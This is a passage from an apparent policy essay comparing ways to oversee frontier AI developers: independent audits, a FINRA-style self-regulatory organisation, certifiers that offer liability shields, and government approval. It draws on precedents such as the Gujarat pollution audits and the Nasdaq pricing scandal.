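If the company's own incentives are unreliable, someone else can check its claims. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff and inspect model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. The audit would cover the whole company, including models used only internally, so it would include an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face incident. Auditors could also choose measures beyond the developer's preferred tests.

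People with no stake in the release would then have the evidence. The first of the scheme's four levels matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements.

The problem is that developers pay their auditors, so an auditor who reports bad results may not get the next contract. Developers now give auditors access mostly through private contracts, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

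Pollution audits provide good evidence that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit can misreport in those companies' favour. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. Measuring pollution is far simpler than judging a frontier model, but auditors in both fields have much the same incentive to keep a client.

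Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, standardizing contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgently looking for other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for company accountants in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

A shortage of experts may be the harder constraint. Many of the people able to judge a frontier developer's work are employed by one or recently were. The paper recommends cooling-off periods for anyone moving between developers and auditors, which would protect auditors' independence but shrink the already small pool of qualified people. Some of its authors also work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. They ask auditors to disclose this kind of interest, but it is no reason to dismiss their argument.

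### A regulator run by its members

Audits alone would not stop developers from undercutting one another. Thomas wants Congress to make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organisation, which would write binding rules under the supervision of a new federal agency. The Frontier Model Forum, which most leading developers already belong to, would serve as that organisation.

The model is FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm that deals with the public must join, and FINRA has more than 3,000 members. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the SEC. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business. Minor changes to its rules take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need the SEC's approval and often take a few months.

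In Thomas's example, a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to pass further tests before release. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum failed to act, the supervising agency could sue. Every developer would face the same rule, so none would gain an advantage by dropping a promise first. The members could agree on such rules without breaking competition law and pay their regulators market salaries.

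The main objection comes from FINRA's own history. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at their customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police the dealers, was an association of those same dealers. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public. Bernie Madoff ran a vast fraud from a firm in the same system, and FINRA created a whistleblower office after it came to light. Critics still say that FINRA is not transparent enough and has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects.

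Thomas counts this record as an advantage because a new body could learn from it. Thomas also notes that the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of this model of regulation outweigh its weaknesses. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so each would be easier to watch than one broker among thousands. Each would also have more power, and the proposal would give each a seat on the board.

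The Nasdaq case is more troubling than Thomas allows, because the dealers had no difficulty cooperating against their customers. A self-regulatory body would help developers keep promises they all want to keep, but it could make things worse where they would all like a looser limit and outsiders would bear the risk. The supervising agency would then have to recognise a weak rule and reject it. That would take experts of its own, and the shortage of such experts in government was one reason for letting the industry write the rules.

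### Certifiers that offer protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and one of Brundage's co-authors, has proposed letting developers voluntarily join a private governing body, certified by the government, in return for a shield against liability. As Thomas describes this model, the body could lose its certification after a serious lapse by one member, and every member would then lose the shield. California's SB 813, still pending in April 2026, has a similar design in which a state commission would license private organisations to verify developers.

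Developers would join voluntarily because the shield is valuable. Certifiers could compete to devise better tests, and could update them faster than a legislature could. The threat of collective punishment gives members a reason to monitor each other, which rivals otherwise lack.

Developers would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Collective punishment is meant to prevent this, but Thomas points out that it weakens when a certifier has only a few members. Decertifying a very large certifier would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate to do it for the same reason they would hesitate to close a large exchange.

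The reward itself is the more serious problem. In the earlier example, the prospect of lawsuits made the developer care about $20 million of a $500 million average loss. A complete liability shield would reduce that to zero and leave victims with nothing from the developer. Safety would then depend entirely on the certifier catching the danger, because the developer would lose even that weak incentive. A partial shield that covered ordinary mistakes but left the developer liable for false statements to its certifier, for example, would do less damage, but it would also give developers less reason to join.

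### Asking the government

The remaining option is to make the developer wait for approval from an official, who gains nothing from the model's sales and can refuse. A written approval also gives rivals and the public something to challenge in court, as the dispute over Kalshi's perpetuals shows.

Thomas doubts that an ordinary agency could do the job. Much of the knowledge it would need is secret or exists only in the heads of developers' staff, and government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret it. Fees from developers, like those New York will charge, could pay for more staff, though not necessarily at the salaries developers offer. An agency that depended on the companies' technical advice could also be captured without any bribery, coming to see the risks as the companies do after years of meeting only with them.

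Approval is just as vulnerable to politics. The CFTC prohibited election contracts under one chair and supported them under another, and it disowned the Gemini case 16 months after winning it. If an AI regulator behaved the same way, a developer whose model failed review could wait for the next administration and reapply.
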